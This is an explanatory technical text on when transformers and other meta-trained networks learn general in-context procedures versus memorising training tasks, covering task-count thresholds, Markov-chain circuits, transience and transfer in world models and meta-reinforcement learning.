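Capacity still matters, at least for small networks. Making the four-layer transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the eight-layer one had no effect. The threshold is therefore not proportional to the number of weights in general, although the eight-layer network has about eight times as many weights as the four-layer one, by the usual count for this architecture, and a threshold about eight times as high.

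A larger network may need more tasks before it generalises, but Kirsch and colleagues found that a network must be large enough to generalise at all. The likely explanation is that a network needs a certain size to carry out a general procedure, and that any extra capacity makes it easier to store tasks instead.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, consistently lowered the regression threshold, so networks generalised with fewer training tasks. It also left the networks above the threshold further from ridge regression, so they learned each new task less exactly. Kirsch and colleagues tried three strengths of weight decay on lists of 1,024 and 16,384 image tasks, and the networks memorised the tasks every time.

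### Why a network passes up a lower loss

Above the threshold, dMMSE would still give a lower training loss than ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the network's use of ridge as a trade-off between loss and complexity. As the number of tasks grows, storing them lowers the loss by less, because dMMSE's predictions get closer to those of ridge. Storing them also adds more complexity, since 32,768 vectors in 8 dimensions contain 262,144 numbers, none of which ridge requires. If gradient descent favours simpler solutions, as much other research suggests, the network can learn ridge first, and switching to dMMSE would then lower the loss only slightly.

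They turn this into a formula that predicts a network's output as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors. The memorising predictor's weight grows with the amount of training and with how much lower its loss is, and shrinks with how much more complex it is. With three numbers fitted in each setting, the formula almost perfectly predicts the outputs of transformers on urn, regression and classification tasks, including for combinations of number of tasks and training time not used in the fitting.

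The formula describes a network as if it weighed the two solutions against each other, but the formula's success doesn't show that gradient descent does this. It also assumes the preference for simplicity that is supposed to explain the result. A fuller explanation would derive from the data how much training each solution requires.

### Counting the numbers to learn

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive this for a simplified model of text. A document contains $T$ words, all drawn from one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. (This is the urn problem from earlier, with topics as urns and words as colours.) The generalising predictor is now

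$$r_t(a) = \frac{C_a + 1}{t + K},$$

where $C_a$ is the count of word $a$ among the first $t$ words. The memorising predictor needs the whole table of topics.

A standard result in statistics says that a learner with $p$ unknown numbers to estimate from $n$ observations has an excess loss of about $p/(2n)$. The table of topics contains about $DK$ unknown numbers. The general rule is much simpler, since apart from the final division it is a linear function of the word counts, and a learner can find it among all such functions by estimating only $K^2$ numbers. With $N$ training documents there are $NT$ words to learn from, so the excess losses are

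$$\frac{DK}{2NT} \;\text{ (storing the topics)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{K^2}{2NT} \;\text{ (the general rule)}.$$

The general rule becomes worth using once its excess is smaller than $G$, the average improvement it brings over treating all words as equally likely. The stored topics become useful when there are about as many training words as numbers in the table. The two solutions should therefore appear at about

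$$N_{\text{general}} = \frac{K^2}{2TG} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_{\text{stored}} = \frac{DK}{T}$$

documents. Only the second depends on the number of topics. For a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, $G$ works out at about 0.23, which gives:

| Topics | Documents for the general rule | Documents for the stored topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 17 | 8 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 |
| 8,192 | 17 | 2,048 |

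With 32 topics, the learner can use the stored solution before the general one is worth using. With 512, it should go through a period of general learning. The dividing line is $K/(2G)$, or about 70 topics. These figures are only rough scales, and specialising fully takes several times more documents than the last column shows.

One-layer transformers followed both scales closely, even though Cagnetta and Christensen had no free parameters with which to improve the fit. With 512 topics, the loss on new and familiar topics fell together at first, but later the loss on familiar topics kept falling while the loss on new ones rose. The number of topics affected when this split happened but not when general learning began. They conclude that general learning must eventually give way as the data grow, unless something limits the network or its training.

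The least secure step in the theory is the inference that whatever has fewer numbers to estimate is learned first. It assumes that a transformer searches among linear functions of the word counts, which Cagnetta and Christensen say they haven't proved.

### Networks that can't store the list

Lu and colleagues solved regression exactly for a simplified attention layer. In the limit of very long contexts and very many training sequences, the gap between its errors on new and seen tasks depends on $\kappa = k/d$, the number of training tasks divided by the dimension:

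$$g_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1 \\[2mm] 0 & \kappa > 1. \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ is a constant that relates the amount of training data to the context length. With fewer tasks than dimensions, the training tasks do not vary in some directions. The gap disappears once the tasks cover every direction. With shorter contexts, the gap shrinks more gradually, in proportion to $1/\kappa$.

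In 8 dimensions, this formula would put the transition at 8 tasks, although it strictly applies only to very large dimensions. For the transformer of Raventós and colleagues, the transition took more than 16,000 tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from what each network can represent. The simplified layer has only about $d^2$ adjustable numbers and can't compute dMMSE, so it can't specialise fully. A transformer can, and it keeps doing so up to a much larger number of tasks. The simplified layer's limitation is also why the theory of Lu and colleagues doesn't include the later return to specialised predictions that Cagnetta and Christensen found.

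More training data can make even this simple layer less accurate. Its errors on both seen and new tasks peak when the number of training sequences is close to $d^2$, because the layer can then only just fit every sequence, including the noise. A penalty on large weights reduces the peak.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, follow a similar layer through training. They break its weights down into independent components, each of which moves towards its final value at its own speed. Starting from zero, component $i$ after time $t$ is

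$$z_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}\big(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\big),$$

where the training data determine $b_i$ and the speed $\Lambda_i$. With inputs in 10 dimensions, the layer had 110 weights to learn. When it trained on 10 sequences, each from a different task, its training loss fell almost to zero while its error on new tasks rose. Ten sequences can determine at most 10 of the 110 components. With 100 sequences, the error on new tasks fell throughout training.

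Since every sequence had its own task, this experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more data. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* separates them by fixing the total at 1.2 million sequences. The gap described earlier narrowed as the number of tasks rose from 24 to 192, while the number of sequences per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250.

### How widely the tasks must vary

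A large set of training tasks can still cover a narrow range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* tests how wide that range has to be for a transformer to generalise beyond it. Each task is a regression vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so it is a point on a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap, which contains every point within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. Every sequence has a new task from the cap, so the network has no fixed list to store. Twelve transformers were trained on caps with $\phi$ from 15 to 180 degrees, where 180 degrees is the whole sphere.

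With caps narrower than about 120 degrees, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120 degrees or wider, they did equally well everywhere, even on vectors almost opposite the pole. Adding noise with variance 0.25 moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

The share of possible tasks that a network trains on can't be the whole explanation for why it can handle the rest. The transition was near 120 degrees in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120-degree cap covers only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. Networks with two, three and ten layers also had the same transition. The required number of tasks, unlike the required spread, rises with dimension and, in small networks, with depth.

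As with the number of tasks, a transformer must depart from the best predictor for the training tasks to generalise, because that predictor rules out every vector outside the cap. If the cap is 120 degrees and the true vector is 175 degrees from the pole, the closest vector allowed is 55 degrees away. Choosing that vector gives a squared error of about 0.85, only slightly below the error of 1 from always answering zero. The transformer's error was far lower. No theory yet explains why the change comes at 120 degrees.

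Training on a narrow cap did help on the learning axis. Networks trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own caps when they had few examples, because training had already given them a rough location for the vector. With many examples, the 15-degree network did worse than least squares even on tasks from its own cap.

Another experiment varied both the spread and the number of training tasks, using 480 networks and lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks. The networks fell into the three groups described earlier. Networks trained on a few tasks scattered over a wide cap often failed even on tasks inside it, presumably because the training tasks were too far apart. Widening the range of training tasks without adding more tasks can therefore make a network worse at tasks within that range.

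The transition angle varies. It was about 135 degrees for a classification problem, and about 60 or 135 degrees for small nonlinear functions, depending on how their parameters were chosen. All these tests changed only the parameters within one type of problem. The paper cites earlier experiments in which transformers largely failed when the type of relationship changed, even after diverse training, and others in which they failed on vectors at right angles to all the training vectors.

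### A larger memory

Training on enough diverse tasks can favour a general learning procedure, but the network also needs room in its state to store what it learns from the context. Kirsch and colleagues compared transformers with several recurrent networks of different sizes and found that state size predicted performance on new tasks better than the number of weights did. Networks with equally large states performed about equally well, whatever their architecture, even when they had very different numbers of weights.

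A transformer's state can be hundreds of times larger than a recurrent network's. In their default transformer, each image adds 2,048 numbers to the state, because each of the 4 layers has 8 attention heads and each head stores a key and a value of 32 numbers apiece. After 100 images the state contains about 200,000 numbers. The standard recurrent network in their main comparison had 512, with 256 in its hidden state and 256 in its memory.

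State size mainly affects the learning axis, because it limits how much a network can retain from its examples. Longer sequences, in both training and testing, also raised final accuracy. Larger versions of the standard recurrent network were harder to train, so some of its weakness may come from training rather than from the size of its memory.

Whether the architecture shares weights also affects where a network falls on the generalisation axis. Earlier general-purpose meta-learners often used the same small set of weights for every input and output, which makes it harder to store facts about particular tasks. Kirsch and colleagues note that this sharing greatly reduces the number of training tasks needed. But the designer has to build in the constraint, and it may rule out some useful learning algorithms.

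### Getting past the plateau

A network may have enough tasks and memory and still fail to find a learning algorithm before training ends. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on 65,536 tasks made from pictures of clothing, the loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the network learned small regularities in its training tasks, and its loss on unseen tasks rose.

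More tasks made the plateau longer, so a network trained for a fixed number of steps can have too many tasks. After 50,000 steps, networks with too few tasks had memorised them, while some with very many were still on the plateau.

Larger batches shortened the plateau, measured in training steps, probably because averaging over more tasks gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights. But they increased the total number of tasks processed before the loss dropped, so they save time only for someone who can process many tasks in parallel.

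A small change to the optimiser also helped. The optimiser was Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero. On the plateau, most gradients were so small that this constant kept the steps small. Reducing the constant shortened the plateau by more than half but made training somewhat unstable.

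The most effective remedy was to make the training tasks less varied. Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed permutation of the labels for part of each batch and random permutations for the rest. The plateau disappeared. The network first memorised the fixed labelling and then learned to learn from examples, even when most of the batch used that labelling (90% in several of their main experiments).

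This shows that an easy regularity can help a network get started. It is consistent with the finding that general learning needs many tasks, because the images were still scrambled in a great many different ways and the remaining labels still varied. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural data such as language contain similar easy parts, but they didn't test this.

Larger batches, the change to Adam and the biased labels all help a network reach a learning solution within the available training time. They can therefore improve both learning and generalisation, but the network will still memorise if the list of tasks is too short.

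### Adding knowledge from earlier training

Pre-trained features mostly affect the learning axis. As described earlier, such features more than doubled the CIFAR10 accuracy of a transformer from Kirsch and colleagues, which had itself been meta-trained only on digits. Transformers with these features still went through the same three phases as the number of tasks grew, so the features made learning faster without removing the need for many tasks.

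The benefit depends on whether the features suit the new images. A second experiment used features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and ordinary photographs for meta-training. Learning was faster on many datasets but not on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

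## Do the different kinds of algorithm run on different circuits?

Two networks can make the same predictions through different internal steps, so comparing outputs can't show whether task identification and general learning are separate mechanisms or two uses of the same one. To find out, researchers have looked inside small transformers trained on Markov chains, a problem simple enough that they can write down the plausible strategies in advance.

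### Four predictors for a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain is one task, defined by a table that gives the probability of each possible transition between states. Park and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues mostly use ten states, so each table has a hundred entries. Before training, they draw a fixed list of random chains. Every training sequence comes from one chain on the list, and the network has to predict each next state. The tests use new sequences, either from listed chains or from newly drawn ones.

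A predictor can retrieve a stored chain or infer a new one from the context, and it can do either from the frequencies of single states or from the frequencies of pairs (which state followed which). That gives four predictors. Let $T^{(k)}_{ab}$ be the probability that stored chain $k$ moves from state $a$ to state $b$, and let $\pi^{(k)}_a$ be the share of time it spends in $a$ in the long run. If the current state is $a$, both retrieval predictors give $b$ the probability

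$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, T^{(k)}_{ab},$$

and they differ only in how they weight the $K$ stored chains after a context $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$q_k \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^{(k)}_{s_i} \;\text{ (single states)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad q_k \propto \pi^{(k)}_{s_1}\prod_{i=2}^{n} T^{(k)}_{s_{i-1}s_i} \;\text{ (pairs)}.$$

The inference predictors use no stored chains. With $C$ possible states, they give $b$ the probability

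$$\frac{n_b + 1}{n + C} \;\text{ (single states)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m_{ab} + 1}{n_a + C} \;\text{ (pairs)},$$

where $n_b$ counts the occurrences of $b$, $m_{ab}$ counts the times $b$ followed $a$, and $n_a$ counts the times anything followed $a$. The single-state version is the urn predictor from earlier sections and ignores the current state.

An invented example with two states, A and B, shows the difference. One stored chain switches state 90% of the time, and the other switches 10% of the time. The context is ABABABA.

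| Predictor | Probability that B comes next | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-state retrieval | 0.50 | Both chains spend half their time in each state, so the frequencies can't separate them |
| Pair retrieval | 0.90 | Six switches in a row point to the switching chain |
| Single-state inference | 0.44 | B makes up three of the seven states |
| Pair inference | 0.80 | B followed A three times out of three |

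If the sequence kept alternating, pair inference would approach 1, but pair retrieval would stay at 0.90 because neither stored chain switches more often than that.

The choice between retrieval and inference matches the generalisation axis of Kirsch and colleagues fairly well. Retrieval is task identification, and inference works equally well on listed and new chains. The choice between single states and pairs isn't their learning axis, because all four predictors can improve as the context grows and so count as learning algorithms. That choice determines what information a predictor takes from the context. For inference, it limits how good the predictions can become, because single-state inference can only learn how common each state is. For retrieval, it mainly affects speed. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with 128 chains, single-state retrieval needs about 1,000 states to come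 close to its best, ten times as many as pair retrieval.

Single-state inference is therefore another poor learner that would look excellent on a test that measured only the gap between familiar and new tasks.

### Placing networks among the four

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on lists of 4 to 2,048 chains and used two tests to place each network. The shuffling test described earlier shows whether a network depends on pairs. The other test measures how close the network is to retrieval:

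1. Draw a second list of random chains, as long as the training list.
2. Draw one more chain that is on neither list, and give the network a sequence from it.
3. Work out the table of transition probabilities that the network's predictions imply.
4. Check whether this table is closer to the training list or to the second list.

A retrieval predictor can only blend training chains, so its table should be closer to the training list, whereas an inference predictor's table should be about equally close to both.

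Together, the tests divided the networks into four regions, and in each region the networks' predictions were close to the corresponding formula's. With enough training, networks came to depend on pairs. Those trained on short lists used retrieval, and those trained on long lists used inference. At intermediate list lengths, a network could switch to inference and then slowly return to retrieval.

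Park and colleagues fitted the mixture of predictors mentioned earlier using only sequences from listed chains, and it still predicted how a network's error on new chains rose and fell during training. With 64 chains, the main component changed from single-state inference to pair inference, and after about 1,000 steps pair retrieval began to replace pair inference. In another run, with 128 chains and a different method of encoding positions, the error on listed chains fell smoothly while the main component changed, so the change was barely visible in the training loss.

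These tests measure behaviour, but Park and colleagues also found some evidence of a change inside the network. They could reconstruct the tables of the training chains from individual neurons when a network was using retrieval, but not when it was using pair inference.

### Tracing the circuits

Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each strategy. Their transformer has two layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running vector of 64 numbers. Because the outputs are added, we can treat the network as a graph in which each edge carries one block's output to a later block. This graph has 23 edges, counting the separate inputs to attention.

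To find out which edges matter, they ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector each edge carried. They then replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over all the sequences, which removes information specific to any one sequence, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges with large effects and cut all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked. Finally, they adjusted the circuit by adding or removing single edges.

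For pair inference, they found an induction head, a circuit already known from language models. It works in two steps:

- The first attention layer attends to the previous state, so each position holds a pair, such as "B, preceded by A".
- If the current state is A, the second attention layer attends to the positions preceded by A and averages the states there. The result is the observed frequency of each state after A.

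This calculation doesn't use any stored chain, so it works just as well on a new one. In the traced network, the pairs also passed through the first feed-forward block, which an induction head doesn't strictly need.

Pair retrieval begins the same way, with the first attention layer forming pairs, but the second attention layer does something different. It attends to nearly the whole sequence and averages what it finds there. Gibson and colleagues describe the circuit as an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder:

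$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The first feed-forward block is the encoder $\lambda$, which turns each pair into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector, $\varphi_n$. The second feed-forward block is the decoder $\psi$, which combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one. The encoder has to be nonlinear. If it added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how common each state was and would lose the information about pairs.

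Gibson and colleagues tested this account directly by transplanting task vectors. They ran a network on a sequence from one chain, saved its task vectors and inserted them while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then combined the current state of the second sequence with the transition probabilities of the first chain. A separate analysis found that the vectors encode which stored chain the sequence probably comes from, not the observed pair frequencies.

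The single-state strategies need smaller circuits. For inference, the first attention layer averages over the sequence and the first feed-forward block turns the average into a prediction. For retrieval, the network also uses the current state and the second feed-forward block.

The different strategies run on different circuits in these networks, although the two pair circuits share their first step. A diagram would make the separation look cleaner than it is. The retrieval circuit came from a network trained on 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, a network restricted to the same edges performed poorly. Restoring a few more edges helped only slightly, but transplanting task vectors still worked.

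The same circuit structure can also run different kinds of algorithm. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal network with an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder, but no way to form an induction head. When trained on a short list, it retrieved stored chains. When trained on a very long list, it approached pair inference if its task vector had at least about 100 entries, enough to hold the whole table of a ten-state chain. An engineer who found this circuit in a network would still need to test the network on new tasks to tell which kind of algorithm the circuit runs.

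### Which circuit forms first

All the networks in this experiment first learn single-state inference. They then learn retrieval if the number of chains is below a first threshold of about 94, or abruptly form an induction head if it is above.

The induction head forms abruptly because its two attention layers depend on each other. The first layer forms pairs and the second matches the current state against them, so each is of little use without the other, and changing either one alone hardly affects the loss near the start of training. A simplified transformer showed how the network gets past this plateau in the loss. In a random chain, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the state just before the current one. This makes attention to the previous state slightly useful by itself, and a similar weak correlation favours matching. When Gibson and colleagues removed the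 first correlation from the data, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, as they had calculated.

Since a longer list slows only the storing of chains, Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to which circuit becomes useful first. Once one circuit predicts well, it removes much of the error that would have trained the other.

They tested this by changing the speed of each process. When they cut the learning signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its strength, without changing the network's architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the second feed-forward block the identity of the chain that produced each sequence made retrieval easier to learn and raised the threshold about tenfold. Chance also mattered near the boundary. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others never did in 50,000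 steps, with few in between.

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) had proposed this explanation for a simpler problem. Each of $K$ random items had a fixed label, +1 or −1. The network received 100 labelled items and then had to label a repeat of one of them, either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from its weights. (This recall is in-weights learning, which is closer to task memorisation than to task identification.) The one-layer transformer switched from recalling to copying when $K$ was about 10,000.

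In their simplified model, an attention head copies and a feed-forward network recalls, and the model adds the two outputs. Copying depends on $\beta$, which sets how strongly attention favours the matching item, and $w$, which sets how much the copied label counts. Early in training these grow as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

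where $N$ is the context length and $c_1$ is the average probability that the recalling part still gives to the wrong label. ($c_2$ is another quantity that depends on recall.) At first $c_1$ is about ½. It shrinks as recall improves, which slows the growth of copying. If it reaches zero soon enough, copying never develops.

The time needed to memorise $K$ items grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to $N$. The model therefore predicts that the threshold grows as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent in the full one-layer transformer was 1.41. Doubling the context raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. Limited capacity can't explain the threshold, because the feed-forward network could memorise 50,000 items if it trained for long enough.

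### How many chains a network can store

Above the first threshold, retrieval can still replace the induction head later. Gibson and colleagues found that this replacement took longer as the list grew. They extrapolated the delay and estimated that the second threshold, above which retrieval would never take over, is about 7,000 chains.

A separate measurement gave a similar figure. It counted a chain as stored if the network predicted the chain's sequences better than pair inference could. With more than about 256 chains, networks stored only some of them, and a straight line through the results reached zero at about 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, so it is less certain that the second threshold exists than that the first does. The count also shows that a single network can identify some of its training tasks while treating the others as new.

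In the minimal network, adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed how many chains the network could use, but removing a layer from the decoder cut the number about tenfold. This suggests that the limit lies in the decoder, and that telling the chains apart is easy compared with producing the right hundred probabilities for each.

### Why generalisation can appear and then fade

Between the two thresholds, a network becomes good at new tasks and then loses the ability with further training, which is called transience. The two-circuit account explains transience well for Markov chains. The induction head forms first because it doesn't have to store anything, and retrieval later replaces it because retrieval predicts the training chains better.

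In Nguyen and Reddy's problem, copying can already give nearly perfect answers, so recall has no comparable advantage. Their explanation for transience needs a penalty on large weights. Once copying works, the loss in their model is approximately

$$a\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2},$$

where $a$ shrinks as recall improves and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The best $w$ satisfies $a\,e^{-w} = \lambda w$. As $a$ approaches zero, so does $w$, and copying disappears because its benefit no longer justifies its cost. Without the penalty, copying persists. The one-layer transformer lost the ability only when the penalty was heavier on the attention head than on the feed-forward network. In the regression experiments, by contrast, weight decay on the whole network helped it generalise, so the effect of a penalty may depend on which circuit bears more of it.

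Wurgaft and colleagues explain transience without referring to circuits. In their formula, described earlier as a trade-off between loss and complexity, the relative weights of the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$ after $t$ training steps satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(M)}{p(G)} = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C.$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex it is. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor and taking the smallest file, then raise it to a fitted power. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are also fitted. Early in training $\Delta C$ dominates and the simpler predictor wins. The first term keeps growing, and the two predictors have equal weight at

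$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Adding tasks raises $\Delta C$ and lowers $\Delta L$, and both changes delay the switch. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio $\Delta C/\Delta L$ would quadruple the time until the switch. In the urn experiments, the delay grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. If $\Delta L$ is almost zero, the switch may never happen in practice, even in a network with room to store every task.

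The trade-off formula covers more problems than the circuit account and gives numerical predictions without access to the weights. But it gives one answer for each combination of training time and number of tasks, so it can't explain why identical networks with different random starting weights end up with different strategies. It also has no separate term for how fast a particular circuit learns, yet slowing one part of the induction head moved the first threshold. Differences in learning speed explain both results. The explanations may still be compatible, since a more complex solution could simply take longer to learn. (They also aren't the work of wholly separate groups, as Gautam Reddy is an author of all three papers.)

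Turnbull and Simon raise a deeper objection to the circuit account by arguing that transience doesn't require competing circuits. The kernel machines described earlier can't form new circuits, yet with enough data they too generalise and then memorise.

Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, keeping the number of training tasks fixed but removing statistical patterns in the list of tasks beyond its mean and covariance. The networks then memorised much later. They conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, not on how many there are. A longer random list usually resembles a normal distribution more closely, which may be why the number of tasks looked decisive in earlier experiments. This result is compatible with the circuits that Gibson and colleagues found, but it suggests that the order in which strategies appear could have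 a more general cause.

### Strategies that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer transformer lost its general strategy without losing the whole circuit behind it. The network received two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from the same class as one of them. Each of the 12,800 classes had a fixed label, so the network could copy the label from the context or use the one it had stored.

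The network first learned to copy. Later it recalled the class's training label, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, even if it was paired with the wrong image. When the label was missing, the network did little better than chance. The final strategy therefore combines stored knowledge with information from the context.

Both strategies used the same attention heads in the second layer, but the heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous item and began attending to the current position. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the behaviour of networks taken from after the initial learning phase. However, holding the first layer fixed from any point in training stopped the strategy from changing further.

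This overlap may explain why copying appears at all. Singh and colleagues found that copying couldn't develop quickly alone and relied on second-layer heads that the slower, final strategy was also helping to form. The two strategies therefore helped each other early on and competed later. When the context contained the query image itself, rather than another image from its class, the final strategy lost its advantage and copying persisted.

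### From two layers to larger models

The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 are specific to one small network and one kind of data. When Park and colleagues made their transformer's internal vectors four times as long, pair inference required 16 times as many chains, about 1,024. Pair inference almost never appeared with only two states instead of ten, even with 2,048 chains, presumably because such small tables are easy to store.

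A transformer's depth affects which circuits it can form. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) explains that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can't do the induction-head task unless it is exponentially wider than a two-layer one. Two layers are enough even when the next state depends on several earlier ones. Consistent with this, the one-layer version of Gibson and colleagues' network learned neither pair strategy. Nguyen and Reddy could use one layer because each of their inputs already combined an item with its label, so the network didn't have to connect the two.

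Deeper networks have more ways to carry out the same strategy. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports three induction circuits that can solve the same problem in a three-layer transformer. The starting weights influence which one the network learns. A two-layer experiment can therefore show that a circuit is sufficient for a strategy, but not that a larger network uses that circuit.

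Large language models contain induction heads and vectors that seem to represent the current task, but Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had yet traced a circuit that produces those vectors. Researchers can cut edges and transplant vectors in these models too, but interpreting the results is harder because ordinary text comes with no list of training tasks and no formulas for ideal retrieval and inference.

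## Which meta-trained systems learn well on familiar tasks but transfer poorly?

Networks that predict camera images, control simulated robots or train other networks can learn well on familiar tasks but transfer poorly, like the small models of regression and Markov chains. The evidence for these networks comes mostly from scores on familiar and new tasks, and a low score on a new task can also mean that the system never learned much on any task.

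### Mazes and cart-poles

The clearest example is the world models of Wang and colleagues, who varied the number of training mazes but kept the amount of data the same. The mazes differ in layout, textures, object positions and the agent's body. Each of the four training sets contains 320 million images, from either 128 or 32,000 mazes, in sequences of either 100 or 10,000 steps. The table shows the prediction quality of L2World, their long-context network, in decibels after 1 step and after 10,000 steps.

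| Training mazes | Steps per sequence | Seen mazes | Gain | Unseen mazes | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 10,000 | 18.54 to 26.00 | 7.46 | 17.54 to 21.52 | 3.98 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 16.80 to 25.05 | 8.25 | 16.37 to 24.65 | 8.28 |
| 128 | 100 | 19.47 to 21.77 | 2.30 | 18.01 to 19.63 | 1.62 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 18.57 to 20.48 | 1.91 | 18.45 to 20.31 | 1.86 |

A rise of 10 decibels means the squared error falls to a tenth. The network trained on long sequences from 128 mazes cut its error by a factor of roughly 5.6 in familiar mazes but only 2.5 in new ones. With 32,000 mazes, the factor was about 6.7 in both. The network trained on 128 mazes was still the best of the four in familiar mazes, by about 1 decibel.

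In the rows for short sequences, the weakness is in learning rather than transfer. The network trained on 100-step sequences from 32,000 mazes did almost equally well in familiar and new mazes, but it gained less than 2 decibels in either. In this experiment, the gap between familiar and new mazes depended mostly on the number of mazes, and the gain depended mostly on the length of the sequences.

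Dreamer, the recurrent network that got slightly worse in new mazes after training on 128 mazes, improved in new mazes after training on 32,000. Its score rose from 16.40 to 21.89 decibels in familiar mazes and from 16.81 to 22.12 in new ones. Its earlier failure to transfer was therefore due, at least in large part, to the training mazes. Its final score was about 3 decibels lower than L2World's, probably because it has a smaller memory.

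Wang and colleagues then trained some of these networks further on 5,000 simulated homes and tested them in new homes. After 10,000 steps, a network first trained on long sequences from 32,000 mazes scored 22.04, while one with no maze training scored 19.81. A network first trained on 128 mazes reached 20.94 after 1,000 steps but fell to 16.46 after 10,000. Because the extra training changed the weights, these scores measure how useful the maze training was as a starting point, not how well the networks could learn about homes from context alone.

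The cart-pole experiments varied the number of training environments and their range separately. All the networks had similar amounts of training data, between 96,000 and 128,000 sequences of 200 steps. A network trained on one cart-pole didn't improve with context, and one trained on four did much better on those four than on others. Training on 16 cart-poles from a wide range of settings worked about as well as training on 8,000 from a narrow range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range worked clearly better than either.

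Wang and colleagues also tested an early checkpoint of the network trained on four cart-poles. It performed worse than the final network on those four but considerably better on new ones. They attribute this to the network making more use of the context while its stored models are still too inaccurate to rely on. This resembles the transience seen in Markov chains, although the test measured only performance and didn't establish a change of circuit. Stopping training early may be an easy way to improve transfer for someone who can't collect more environments.

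### RL² and a learned loss function

RL² puts the whole learning procedure into a recurrent network. MetaGenRL, from Kirsch's thesis, learns only one part of an otherwise hand-designed algorithm, the loss function whose gradient changes an agent's weights. Meta-training works like this:

1. Several agents act in their own environments and store their experience. A standard rule trains a critic for each agent, a network $Q$ that estimates how much reward will follow an action.
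2. A shared loss function $L_\alpha$, which is a small recurrent network with weights $\alpha$, takes in the stored experience and outputs a number. Each agent's weights $\phi$ take a step down its gradient, to $\phi' = \phi - \nabla_\phi L_\alpha$.
3. The critic estimates how good the changed agent's actions are, and gradient ascent adjusts $\alpha$ to increase $Q(s, \pi_{\phi'}(s))$, where $\pi_{\phi'}(s)$ is the action that the changed agent takes in situation $s$.

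At test time $\alpha$ stays fixed, and the loss function trains a new agent that starts from random weights.

Kirsch compared the two methods on a two-legged running robot (Cheetah), a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and a landing spacecraft (Lunar). The numbers are average total rewards. PPO is a widely used human-designed algorithm.

| Method | Meta-training | Cheetah | Hopper | Lunar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
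| RL² | Cheetah and Lunar | 2,218 | 5 (new) | 283 |
| MetaGenRL | Cheetah and Lunar | 2,552 | 2,363 (new) | 258 |
| RL² | Cheetah and Hopper | 5,180 | 289 | −479 (new) |
| MetaGenRL | Cheetah and Hopper | 2,185 | 2,439 | 18 (new) |
| PPO | none | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |

After training on Lunar, RL² scored 283 on it but earned almost nothing on Hopper, which it had never encountered. Its reward on Lunar was near the maximum from the start of the test and didn't rise, so the high score is evidence of a stored policy, not of learning. On Lunar this network is closer to a memoriser than to an identifier, unlike the RL² agents described earlier, which used one attempt at a maze to improve the next.

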